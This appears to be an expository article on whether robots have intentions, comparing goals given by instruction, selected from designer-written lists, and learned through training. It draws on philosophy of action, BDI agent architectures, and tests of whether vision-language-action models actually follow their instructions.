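# Layers of intentionality in robot action: instructed, selected and learned goals

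## Goals, intentions and the three sources

A robot's goal is the state of the world that its actions serve to bring about, such as a clean floor, a full battery or a parcel at the right door. A person can give the robot a goal in words or by pressing a button. Designers can write a few goals into the software and let the robot choose among them. Engineers can also train the robot using a rule that scores its behaviour, in which case the goal forms during training and may never be written down. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether having goals in any of these ways gives a robot intentions of its own, or whether the intentions always belong to the people who design, train or instruct it. The answer affects who is to blame when a robot does harm.

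### One robot in three versions

A household robot with a wheeled base, one arm, a gripper and a camera picks up a red cup from the kitchen counter and sets it down on the dining table. Three versions of this robot could do this and appear identical from the outside.

The instructed robot brings the cup because someone in the house said "bring the red cup to the table". The selecting robot brings it without being told to. Its software holds a list of goals that its designers wrote ("bring cup", "recharge" and "wipe table") and a rule for choosing among them, which selected "bring cup". The trained robot learned to bring the cup from people's preferences, without an instruction or a list. Its engineers showed people pairs of recordings of robot behaviour and asked which they preferred. People preferred the recordings in which the cup ended up on the table. The engineers fitted a scoring rule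 to these answers and trained the robot until its behaviour scored well.

A visitor watching through the window could not tell which of the three versions was at work. All three have the same task goal, which is the state that the robot's current activity serves to bring about. Here, that state is the red cup being on the table. The versions differ in their goal source, which is whatever determined that task goal.

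### Intentionality and intention

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at it. The spoken sentence and the entry on the list are both about a cup. A map in the robot's memory that marks a red object at the far end of the counter is also about the cup, though philosophers dispute whether it is so in its own right or only because people use it that way. Intention is a narrower concept. It is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides planning and action. Every intention has intentionality, but so does a belief, which involves no such commitment.

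Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects his basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The cup robot's map and goal differ in the same way. If the map shows the cup on the counter and the cup is elsewhere, the robot should change the map. If the goal is to have the cup on the table and it is elsewhere, the robot should move the cup.

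Anscombe begins with three ways people speak of intention, and they apply fairly easily to a robot. The first is an intention for the future. If the robot's schedule at noon already contains a cup delivery at six, that would be such an intention. The second is intentional action. When the gripper closes on the cup, one can ask whether it does so intentionally or because of a motor fault. The third is the intention with which something is done, such as rolling towards the kitchen to fetch the cup.

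Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that", but it still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason". "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "Why?", but it gives a cause rather than a reason for acting. She places "I put it down because he told me to" between the two, where the line between reason and cause is not sharp. The instructed robot is in this same position. The spoken command may have triggered the arm's movement much as a bang makes someone jump, or it may have worked as a reason, something the robot could weigh against other things, and the wording of the command would be the same in both cases.

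Whether to look inside a robot for its intention depends on what an intention is. Anscombe thought that when we call an action intentional, we are not referring to an extra feature attached to it at the time. Most philosophers now treat intention as a mental state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a deep opposition between the two views. Those who treat intention as a state point to cases of pure intending, such as someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Anscombe's followers reply that anyone who intends to do something is already under way with it, however faintly. Their view has trouble with a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He can no longer be walking home by the shortest route, yet that is still what he intends. If intention is a state, an engineer can hope to find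 it in the robot, perhaps as an entry in a stored plan. If it depends on which descriptions and questions fit the robot's behaviour, reading out the memory will not settle what the robot intends.

Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that very thing. He imagines a player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, aiming a missile at a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, so trying for both raises his chance of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill and in the way he was trying to, so surely he hit it intentionally. If this required an intention to hit target one, then by symmetry he must also have intended to hit target two, and he would have held two intentions that he knew could not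 both succeed. That would have been irrational, but his strategy was sensible, so he can have hit target one intentionally without intending to hit it. Evidence that a robot moved a cup intentionally would therefore not by itself prove that it intended to move the cup.

### What an intention does

Bratman's positive account starts with why agents decide what to do in advance rather than at the moment of acting. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so agents cannot leave all of it to the last moment. People also have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

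His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Since he intends to take it, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions also rule out some solutions. He plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab or the bus after the meeting, and he can weigh speed against cost in choosing between them. Once he has settled on a cab at six, that intention controls what he does at six, unless something intervenes. Desires, unlike intentions, don't have to be jointly achievable. A person who knows there is time for only one can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today without making a mistake, but it would be a mistake to intend both.

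Intentions also lead agents to track whether their attempts succeed. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's account into a formal model of commitment for artificial agents. A 1994 summary of their theory, headed *Cohen and Levesque*, lists this tracking as a mark of intention, along with a tendency to try again after failure. If the cup slips from the gripper, a robot with both traits goes back for it.

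Intentions also resist reconsideration. Bratman holds that it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even if the agent would have dropped it on reflection, because reconsidering takes time and effort and tends to upset other plans. This condition is demanding for a machine. A robot that recalculates the best action from scratch ten times a second may choose "bring cup" every time and deliver the cup successfully, but it keeps to the plan only because each calculation gives the same result. Bratman was describing people, "planning agents like us", and a machine with computing power to spare may have less need of such stability, and therefore less need of intentions in his sense.

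### What a goal is

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve by its own action. The states are equivalent because some variables do not matter. For example, the goal of having a cup on the table is met whichever end the cup stands at, wherever its handle points, and whether the room is warm or cold. General improvement, such as "more reward", is not a goal in this narrow sense because it specifies no value to reach and so is never completed. A wish for a sunny day is not a goal either, because nothing the agent does could bring one about.

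Rolf and Asada add that a goal is useless unless the agent can also detect the effect of its action in the same terms as the goal and compare the two. For the robot, this means locating the cup in the camera image and checking its position against the table.

The weakness in the definition is the verb "desires". Rolf and Asada say that a goal describes a desire that already exists at a lower level, in a system of rewards or values, and does not create it. This account suits the trained robot well and the instructed robot badly. Rolf and Asada deliberately left aside agents that someone tells what to do, because they wanted to know how an agent could acquire goals without a teacher. "Task goal", as defined above, does not mention desire, so it can apply to all three versions without prejudging anything.

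A thermostat's setting has most of the features of a goal. If it is set to 20 degrees, every state of the house with the room at that temperature counts as equivalent. The device switches the boiler, measures the result and compares it with the setting on a single scale. Rolf and Asada's examples of goals in motor control include a similar setting, the desired speed of an electric motor. But the thermostat has no underlying reward or value system for the setting to describe, and the only obvious desire for warmth is the householder's. The device also can't distinguish whether the boiler or sunshine brought the room to 20 degrees, because the reading is the same either way, so it barely meets the condition "by its own action".

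Roboticists have met the same difficulty. Zech, Renaudo and colleagues (2018), in *Action representations in robotics*, left plain controllers out of their survey. They granted that one could see a controller as representing an action by its goal, the setpoint, but objected that it lacks most other features of an action representation. The thermostat's case is clearer under Bratman's roles than under the definition of a goal. The thermostat keeps going until the room is warm, which looks a little like tracking, but it never has to work out a means and has no competing plans to exclude. On a generous reading it has a task goal, but on Bratman's account it has no intention. The selecting robot may not be very different, since a rule that sends it to its charger whenever the battery drops below a fifth of its capacity works like a thermostat.

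### Policies and reward functions

A policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. In trained robots, it is often a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands many times a second. An engineer can also write a policy by hand as a set of conditions and responses. Either kind of policy can control the robot's movements without containing an explicit goal such as "cup on table". The trained robot may bring the cup every evening even though an engineer could not identify any of its network's millions of weights as the goal.

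A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions. Training adjusts the policy so that its actions score higher; some robots use the reward function directly instead, to choose among plans. Rolf and Asada give a formula from motor control that turns a goal into a reward:

r(x\*, a) = −‖x\* − f(a)‖² + e(a)

Here x\* is the goal, say a spot on the table, a is the robot's action, and f(a) is where the cup ends up. The first term is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between x\* and f(a). The second, e(a), separates actions that end in the same place, for instance by favouring the one that takes less effort. Rolf and Asada's main result goes in the other direction, from rewards to goals. Engineers can write a reward function by hand. They can also estimate one from data, such as the choices people made between recordings of the cup robot, and this is called a learned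 reward function. After training, the policy can run without the reward function, so the trained robot crossing the kitchen may not be computing a score.

### Source and level

Describing intentionality in "layers" combines two separate questions. The first is which source set the goal: an instruction, a selection from the designers' list, or a learned reward function. The second is at which level of the robot that source set it, from the maker's purpose down to a single movement.

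Anscombe's best-known case illustrates levels of intention. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills the water supply of a house and poisons the people inside. If we ask why he moves his arm, and then why he pumps, each answer gives the intention behind the action described in the previous step. As Thompson notes, this series reverses the agent's own reasoning, which goes from end to means. For the cup robot, the series might run from closing the gripper to lifting the cup, taking it to the table, and getting the table ready for dinner. The manufacturer's purpose of selling a robot that people find useful is at a higher level still.

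The householder's instruction set the robot's goal only at the level of the task. Nobody told the robot how wide to open its gripper. Training may have shaped the grip, or a designer may have listed three grips for the robot to choose from. One robot can therefore pursue an instructed goal at the level of the task and a learned one at the level of the hand, so calling its goal "learned" or "instructed" conveys little unless the level is named. Rolf and Asada's account is compatible with this, because they allow each subsystem one active goal at a time and different subsystems can have different goals. Unlike the man at the pump, who can answer every "Why?" himself, the robot depends on other people for the answers at the highest levels, and much of the philosophical dispute is about where that dependence begins.

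Research on human-robot interaction has mostly sorted robots by autonomy instead. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four leading venues and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of these, it meant what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator's involvement. Only three meant intentional autonomy, the degree to which a robot is directed at a goal and has knowledge of it, where "knowledge" requires only an internal representation that keeps the robot on target. The two need separate names because a robot that wanders at random, with no operator and no goal, has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy.

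A robot can have high intentional autonomy without setting its own goals. Kim and colleagues associate intentional autonomy with internal rather than imposed goals, but their example of a high scorer is a game-playing robot that picks moves to improve its chance of winning, and such a robot need not have chosen winning as its aim. Their taxonomy lists goal setting separately, as one of several abilities under "cognitive autonomy". They also do not divide goals by the three sources. The closest they come is a definition quoted from earlier work, which includes a goal "either given to or created by the robot", and a separate scale for how much of a robot's behaviour its programmers specified before it started running. That scale does not measure where the goal came from. A robot that receives only a destination and finds its own way there scores high, although a person chose the destination.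 All three cup robots could score the same on the operational and intentional scales once the householder has finished speaking.

Kim and colleagues consider the objection that no robot can have intentional autonomy, since people build robots and robots act on human inputs. In reply, they compare the robot to a child whose parents have grounded her: she is less independent than before, but she can still think and set goals. The comparison works for constraints on carrying out a goal but less well for the goal's origin, because the child had plans for the evening before her parents stepped in, while the instructed robot had no goal until somebody asked for the cup.

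## Goals given by explicit instruction

### From words to movement

The instruction "Bring the red cup to the table" specifies no distances, joint angles or forces. To follow it, a robot has to match "the red cup" to one object in its camera image and "the table" to a surface, a step roboticists call grounding. The robot's software can then set a goal condition, a statement that becomes true when the cup is on the table, and search for actions that would make it true. Alternatively, it can feed the words and the camera image into a policy trained on many pairs of instructions and movements. Either way, the task has stages, such as reaching the counter, gripping the cup and crossing the kitchen, and each stage requires commands to the motors.

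*HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides these jobs among separate programs in a two-armed household robot. One model takes in the spoken request and the video and writes out the task, the objects to handle, the destination and a rough plan. Another follows the robot's progress and repeatedly chooses whether to continue the current stage, switch to the next or stop because the request is complete. When it switches, it writes a subgoal for the next stage and a completion condition, which is an observable state that marks the end of the stage. One network turns driving subgoals into base movements, and another turns object-handling subgoals into arm movements. On the real robot, the driving network completed 81% of 32 stages and the arm network succeeded in 68% of 60 pick-and-place trials. The complete system fulfilled only five of 27 requests because errors in perception, planning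 and execution accumulated.

### Goals written down and goals left implicit

A planner stores its goal as a symbol. In Gomez, Sridharan and Riley's *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), a robot has to get two books into a library. The program represents locations with statements such as loc(book1, library), and the goal is a state in which that statement and its counterpart for the second book are both true. The planner searches for a sequence of actions predicted to reach that state: go to the library, put down the first book, go to the kitchen, pick up the second, and so on. An engineer can find the goal in memory, read it and change it. The program can also compare the goal with what the robot observes, as Rolf and Asada required of a useful goal.

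A vision-language-action model works differently. It is a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, write such a policy as

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | o, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the instruction, o is what the robot has observed so far, and aₜ is its action at time t, drawn from the probabilities that the policy π assigns to possible actions. The formula has no term for the goal. Zhao and colleagues include a symbol for the goal that matches the instruction in their definition of a test episode, and they use it to score the robot from outside. The network may still represent the goal in its internal activity, but its design does not require this, and an engineer would have to run experiments to find such a representation.

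*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these networks output only short runs of motor commands and a stop signal, so how they break down a task, recognize that it is finished and recover from mistakes remains implicit. If the robot closes the oven with one ingredient still outside, nothing in its interface would reveal the omission. The paper's remedy is to keep the network as one tool inside a program that handles these decisions explicitly. Zhang and colleagues' robot has a similar arrangement, so the arm network gets its immediate instructions from another program, not from a person.

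### What the speaker leaves open

People leave out what they expect the listener to infer. Robots that scored a fixed list of skills against a request could handle "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" when a sponge was the only cleaning tool around. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied requests that give the robot less information. In their example, a woman tidying a room asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" She doesn't say what "that" is, but the robot has watched her put several books into a box, so it can infer that she wants all the books in the box and look for a book on the sofa.

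Their method separates the person's plan from the robot's task. The woman's current subgoal might be "there is a box y such that every book x is in y", whereas the robot's task is only for her to be holding a particular book. The robot sees her past actions, the present state of the room and her request, and must predict the task before choosing any action. In an extended version, it predicts her subgoal first and uses that to predict the task.

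Wan and colleagues tested this on HandMeThat, a text-only household simulation with four levels of ambiguity. At level 1 the request is unambiguous. At level 2 the person's earlier actions resolve the ambiguity. Level 3 also requires reasoning about why the person chose particular words. If the sofa holds the only coat in the room and one of many books, "from the sofa" suggests the book, because the word "coat" would have been enough to identify the coat. At level 4 the available information still leaves several possible objects, such as different fruits for a picnic. The robot had one attempt of four or five steps, so it could not succeed by trying every object. The table gives success rates in per cent for people and for small networks that Wan and colleagues trained from scratch.

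| Level | Acts directly | Infers the task first | Infers the plan, then the task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 80 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 30 |

Inferring the task first helped at every level and gave an average of 64.5%. Inferring the wider plan as well helped only at level 4 and lowered performance at level 1, where there was nothing to resolve. The large language model GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to reason in the same steps, scored 36% at level 2 and less than 20% at levels 3 and 4. The networks' lead over people on the hardest requests should be read with some caution, because nobody can deduce which fruit the simulated person wants. A network that beats people there has probably learned patterns in the simulation, as Wan and colleagues suggest when they credit a "strong prior".

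Those results are from text and models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues recorded real requests in furnished rooms, with the speaker wearing gaze-tracking glasses. They found that most of the information the robot needed to find the object was not in the spoken request. From the words alone, a current vision-language model identified the right object locations 20% of the time. The robot's camera view raised this to 55%, the speaker's view to 71%, and her gaze to 78%.

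This complicates the idea that an instruction is the source of the goal. Devin, Milliez and colleagues (2016), in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture*, distinguish a goal that a person directly orders the robot to pursue from one that the robot infers by watching people and then offers to help with. The request about the sofa has elements of both, because the woman tells the robot to hand her something but the robot has to infer what. It still seems right to call the goal instructed, since the robot is trying to work out what she meant, and she could correct it by saying "no, the other one".

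### A robot that keeps to its goal

Gomez and colleagues gave their book-carrying robot rules about commitment, taken from earlier work on logic-based agents. Non-procrastination means that the robot carries out an intended action as soon as it can, and persistence means that an unfulfilled intention stays in force. The program groups a goal, a plan for reaching it and a name into an "activity". An action counts as intended if it is the next step in the current activity and the program predicts that the activity will reach the goal. If the prediction fails, the program labels the activity futile, makes stopping it the next intended action, and looks for another plan. Gomez and colleagues call the variables that record all this "mental" only to distinguish them from variables about books and doors.

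These rules apply at the level of rooms and whole objects. To carry out "move to the library", the robot uses a finer model that divides rooms into grid cells and a cup into its base and handle. The finer model covers only what matters to the current step and the goal; without that restriction, planning failed in every trial once there were four objects and five rooms. Gomez and colleagues deliberately kept the rules about intention out of the finer model, so the robot's intended actions include going to the library but not crossing a particular cell on the way.

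Simulations compared the robot with an ordinary planner that checked only the effects of its current action, using about 800 pairs of trials in each of five scenarios. Overall, the robot with the intention rules achieved its goal every time, against 74% for the ordinary planner. When nothing unexpected happened, both always succeeded and the ordinary planner was faster. When someone else had already moved the second book to the library, both succeeded again, but the ordinary planner took about three times as long because it kept looking for the book elsewhere. The gap was widest when someone removed the first book from the library while the robot was fetching the second. The robot with the intention rules noticed and went after the first book, while the ordinary planner put down the second book and stopped, so it failed in every trial.

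Those simulations left out errors in sensing and movement. The system was also tested on physical robots, in about 50 trials on a tabletop arm and about 50 on a wheeled base. The full system always reached its goal, but without the intention rules it succeeded only about 60% of the time. In one trial, the wheeled robot had to take a bottle and a cup to the library, with a person loading and unloading it because it had no arm. While the robot was carrying the bottle, someone moved the cup to the library. The robot saw the cup when it delivered the bottle and ended its plan. Without the rules, it went back to the office for the cup, which was no longer there.

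The trials measured how useful it is to watch for events relevant to the goal, and the ordinary planner was bound to fail in the missing-book scenario because it did not check for them. The trials did not test whether the robot has intentions, and a programmer could add the same checks without mentioning intention. Still, the checks track whether an attempt has succeeded, which Cohen and Levesque listed as a mark of intention.

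### Changing the instruction

The goal of Gomez and colleagues' robot clearly comes from outside the program, because someone has to select it. For a vision-language-action model, the source of the goal needs checking. Suppose the demonstrator carried the red cup to the table in every training recording of a certain kitchen. The network could then learn to bring the cup whenever the camera shows that kitchen, whatever the instruction, and it would appear to obey the householder perfectly until she asked for something else.

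One way to check whether a model uses its instructions is to remove them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on models trained for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, averaged 96.9% success with instructions and 51.7% without them. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of an open-source model, fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. The effect varied by task group. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and mainly the instructions distinguish one task from another, both models fell to about 10%. In the group that varies the object, OpenVLA-OFT did almost exactly as well without instructions as with them.

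*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already found that a blank instruction made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT on those object tasks. But it reported a serious loss only on long tasks, where Fang and colleagues found a modest one. The two tests may have used different versions of the model. Fang and colleagues' pattern is easier to explain, because a model that can't tell from the picture which task to do should fail without an instruction.

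*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) gave a robot strings of letters such as "xxx" instead of the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket, and the robot made almost the same movements as before. When the testers took the salad dressing away, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood.

Engineers can also leave out the instructions during training. *LangForce* (2026) did so for a humanoid robot's tabletop tasks in simulation, and the resulting model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. This mostly shows that a robot can do nearly as well on this test without instructions. A model trained with instructions might still use them to succeed. Results from blank instructions don't rule this out, since a model that can succeed without an instruction may still use one when it is given.

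In a better test, Fang and colleagues kept the familiar LIBERO scenes but gave the models new, feasible tasks. π0.5 carried out the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. The old target seems to have drawn the models toward it. In one group of tasks, removing it from the scene doubled their average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. In most of these trials, then, the instruction did not give the robot its goal. If the robot had a goal, training had fixed it and the scene had triggered it.

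Zhao and colleagues got quite a different result with the same model, π0.5. Their scenes contained six objects that the robot could plausibly pick up, and they trained the model on demonstrations that spread the choice of target evenly across objects. In 100 fixed scenes, the arm reached the named object 74% of the time. When the researchers named another object in the same scene, the arm reached that one 72% of the time, so the words did determine the target. The contrast with Fang and colleagues suggests that whether a robot's goal comes from the instruction depends less on the type of model than on whether its training scenes ever made the words necessary for identifying the target.

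The arm reached for an object even when the instruction gave it no valid target. It did so in all 100 scenes when the instruction was empty, and in 99 when the instruction named something that was not there. Every task in the model's additional training began with picking something up, so little in that training would have taught it to hold still. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language can redirect the grasp but does not fully control whether one begins. The goal of a single grasp can therefore come partly from training, which supplies "pick something up", and partly from the instruction, which supplies "the red one".

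Fang and colleagues also tried to give the words more influence. They computed one action without the instruction, a₀, and one with it, a₁, and had the robot perform

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

The difference a₁ − a₀ is the instruction's contribution, and a value of ω above 1 exaggerates it. When a separately trained, vision-only network supplied a₀, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of trials in which it performed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot was still more likely to do the old task than the one it had been told to do.

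A robot's behaviour can change with the instruction even if the robot is not responding to what the words mean. If "fetch the red cup" works and "get me the red cup" does not, the sentence may be little more than a label for a memorised routine. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that tests based on LIBERO have reached opposite conclusions, with some finding that models largely ignore the instruction and others that rewording it makes their performance collapse. One test found losses of 22 to 52 percentage points across seven models. The results differ partly because the testers reworded the instructions in different ways. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points when the rewording could change the names of objects, but only 10 when every reference to an object stayed the same. The original OpenVLA lost 37 points even when those references stayed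 the same.

A robot that takes its goal from an instruction should therefore change its behaviour when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested for both in π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. He used activation patching, copying internal activity from a run with one instruction into a run with another and measuring how much the resulting action changed. Empty instructions and words about direction strongly affected both models. Abstract rewording had comparatively little effect, as it should, but so did naming an absent object, where a large effect would have been better. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four models and found that a random sentence reduced success in all of them, while swapping one noun usually did less harm, by an amount that varied with the task. Yet either change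 altered the actions that the models were preparing in their intermediate layers, so a word can evidently affect a model's internal activity without much effect on what the arm does.

These tests are hard to build. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) notes that if "red mug" is replaced with another red object, the new description may fit two objects or name one the gripper can't hold. The paper's own test, RoboTwin-IF, starts from pairs of goals that differ in one respect and are both possible in the same opening scene. Software then derives the instruction and the success check from a structured description of each goal. The tester therefore writes down an explicit goal of the kind that the network may lack.

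### Orders and intentions

Suppose a manager tells an employee to take a parcel to the storeroom. The employee may not care about the parcel and would never have thought of moving it, but as she carries it down the corridor she intends to take it to the storeroom, even if the manager is legally responsible for what happens. So the fact that someone else gave a robot its goal doesn't by itself show that the robot has no intention of its own. If it did, the employee would have no intention either.

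The comparison removes one reason for denying that an instructed robot has intentions, but it gives no reason to think that the robot has them. We take the employee to intend the delivery because of what she does after receiving the order. In Bratman's terms, she works out means, rules out conflicting plans and tracks whether she is succeeding, without reconsidering at every step whether to make the delivery. The comparison supports attributing intentions to a robot only if the robot does the same.

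Some robots do not even obey their instructions. An employee who hears a new order but carries on with her usual work has not obeyed it, and her intention, whatever it is, did not come from the order. π0.5 did much the same in most of Fang and colleagues' trials. In Zhao and colleagues' scenes, it picked out the named object, but it also reached for something when the instruction was blank, whereas an employee given a blank note would normally ask what it meant.

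Even when a vision-language-action model follows its instructions, it is hard to find evidence that it does the other things the employee does. If the cup slips and the robot reaches for it again, the robot may be tracking its success, or it may only be responding to a new image of a cup on the counter. The robot that closed its gripper on the absent salad dressing was not checking even the most basic condition for success, that the object was there. A single network of this kind also has no obvious place for a second plan that the current one could exclude.

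Gomez and colleagues' robot does much better. It works out means to its goal, drops a plan that will no longer work, and detects success and failure even when its own actions didn't cause them. Its rules also prevent it from starting a new activity while the current one is active and still valid, which is a simple form of exclusion. Devin and colleagues cite a definition from psychology of an intention as a plan of action chosen to reach a goal. By that definition, a person's order supplies the goal, and the robot forms the intention when it settles on a plan. But a satellite navigation system also chooses a plan for reaching a destination, so the definition may be too broad.

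Gomez and colleagues' robot differs from the employee in how it takes on a goal. Their program includes actions for selecting and abandoning goals, but it treats both as performed by a person or another system. The robot can abandon a plan as futile, but not the goal itself. If the employee has promised to collect her son at five and her manager asks her to stay until six, she has to refuse, bargain or break the promise, and the order is one consideration among several. The robot takes a new goal as given and plans accordingly. Its order therefore looks more like a cause of action than a reason for it, a distinction Anscombe found hard to draw for "because he told me to".

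How much this matters depends on whether an agent must be able to reject a goal in order to intend it. A well-drilled soldier who marches to the gate without considering any alternative still intends to reach it, so intending a goal can't require deliberating about it. A defender of robot intentions can say that the book-carrying robot is like this soldier, but the soldier has other aims and beliefs that could count against the order even when he isn't thinking about them. He would stop if he saw a child in the way or learned that the order was a mistake. The robot would stop for a locked door, because that affects whether the plan will work, but its program contains nothing that could count against having the books in the library.

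## Goals selected from pre-defined options

Gomez and colleagues' robot could abandon a plan that no longer worked, but a person had to choose its goals. The selecting robot chooses its own goals, although its designers wrote both the list of goals and the rule for choosing among them.

### Events, plans and commitments

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software is a long-established way to build such a robot. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) define beliefs as the program's information about the world, desires as the objectives it could pursue, and intentions as the courses of action it has adopted. Desires can conflict with one another.

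The designers also supply a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event and a precondition, which determine when the robot can use it, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. The cup robot's "bring cup" plan might have "the camera detects a cup on the counter" as its triggering event and "the gripper is empty" as its precondition. The triggering event for "recharge" might be the battery dropping below a fifth of its capacity.

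The program then repeats a cycle, which starts by reading the latest events and collecting the plans whose conditions hold. A deliberation step adopts one or more of these plans as intentions. The program carries out the next action, takes in new events and deletes any intention that has succeeded or become impossible. If the cup appears on the counter just as the battery runs low, both plans become candidates. The deliberation step can adopt "recharge" alone, or adopt both and suspend "bring cup" until the battery is full. An instruction can enter the same cycle as an external event, a category that includes new top-level goals in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of such programs.

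Rao and Georgeff argue that the program needs intentions because the world changes while it is working. If it chose afresh at every step, it could still be calculating when the situation changed again. If it always finished what it had started, it could carry on with a plan that no longer made sense. Storing the current choice lets it reconsider only when something significant happens. An intention here is the stored result of the latest choice, and the term does not imply that the program has a mind.

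How long the program keeps this choice depends on its commitment strategy. Suppose someone drops the cup and it breaks. A blindly committed robot rejects any new belief that conflicts with its plan, so it keeps trying to fetch the cup. A single-minded robot accepts the new belief and gives up. An open-minded robot also gives up if its desires change, for instance because the family has decided to eat out. Rao and Georgeff leave the choice of strategy to the application's designers, who therefore decide how readily the robot gives up a goal as well as which goals it can pursue.

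Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system that was on trial with live radar data at Sydney airport. The program that sequenced arrivals was single-minded, meaning that it kept to a landing schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Classical decision theory would have required it to recalculate the entire sequence whenever the wind changed.

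### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque analysed intention as a choice of goal combined with a commitment to it, and they made the commitment precise by stating when an agent can drop the goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition. An agent x has a persistent goal p, for a reason q, if

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(D, GOAL(x, ◇p))

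where D = BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)

BEL means "believes" and GOAL means "has as a goal". ◇p means that p will be true at some time, and □¬p means that it never will be. Let p be "the cup is on the table" and q be "the family is eating at home". In the first clause, the robot believes that the cup is not on the table yet. In the second, the choice, the robot has the goal that the cup will be there at some point. In the third, the commitment, the robot keeps this goal at least until it believes that the cup is there, that the cup will never be there, or that the family is not eating at home. Without q, the robot can drop the goal only when it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible, which Levesque and colleagues call fanatical commitment.

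An agent intends an action only if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. A robot that pushes crockery around at random and occasionally checks whether the cup has reached the table does not meet this condition. It may be committed to the cup being there, but it does not intend to carry it there.

The definition does not depend on who wrote p, so a goal from the designers' list can satisfy it as well as one that the robot invented. The conditions about belief are harder for a real program to meet. Rao and Georgeff describe practical BDI systems that explicitly represent only simple facts about the present, so these systems cannot directly store the belief that the cup will never reach the table. Such a program would have to treat some other condition, such as having no applicable plan left, as a sign that the goal is impossible.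 It might then give up on moving the cup because a door was locked, even if someone was about to unlock it.

A robot that satisfies the definition could also drop its goal without telling anyone. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this problem with one driver leading another home. If each has only an individual intention, the follower can pull over to enjoy the scenery as soon as he recognises the way, leaving the leader to wonder what happened. They therefore define a joint commitment, under which anyone who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible becomes committed to telling the other. A household robot with such a commitment would report the broken cup before moving on to its next goal.

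### Scoring a fixed list of skills

BDI designers have to foresee which events should trigger which plans. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a large language model to avoid this. Their system, SayCan, gave a kitchen robot a list of short skills such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". A person made a request in ordinary words, and the program scored every skill on the list:

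score = usefulness for the request × chance of success

The language model estimated the probability that a skill's description was the right next step, and a separate network used the robot's camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed. The program multiplied the two probabilities to score each skill, which assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress on the request. The robot performed the skill with the highest score, then the program added that skill's name to the text it gave the language model and scored the skills again. The list of skills also included "done", which ended the task when chosen.

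With invented numbers, suppose the cup robot is in the hallway when someone asks for the cup.

| Where the robot is | Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Pick up cup | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Hallway | Go to kitchen | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | Pick up cup | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Kitchen | Go to kitchen | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Picking up the cup is the more useful step from the start, but the robot goes to the kitchen first because trying to grip the cup from the hallway would probably fail.

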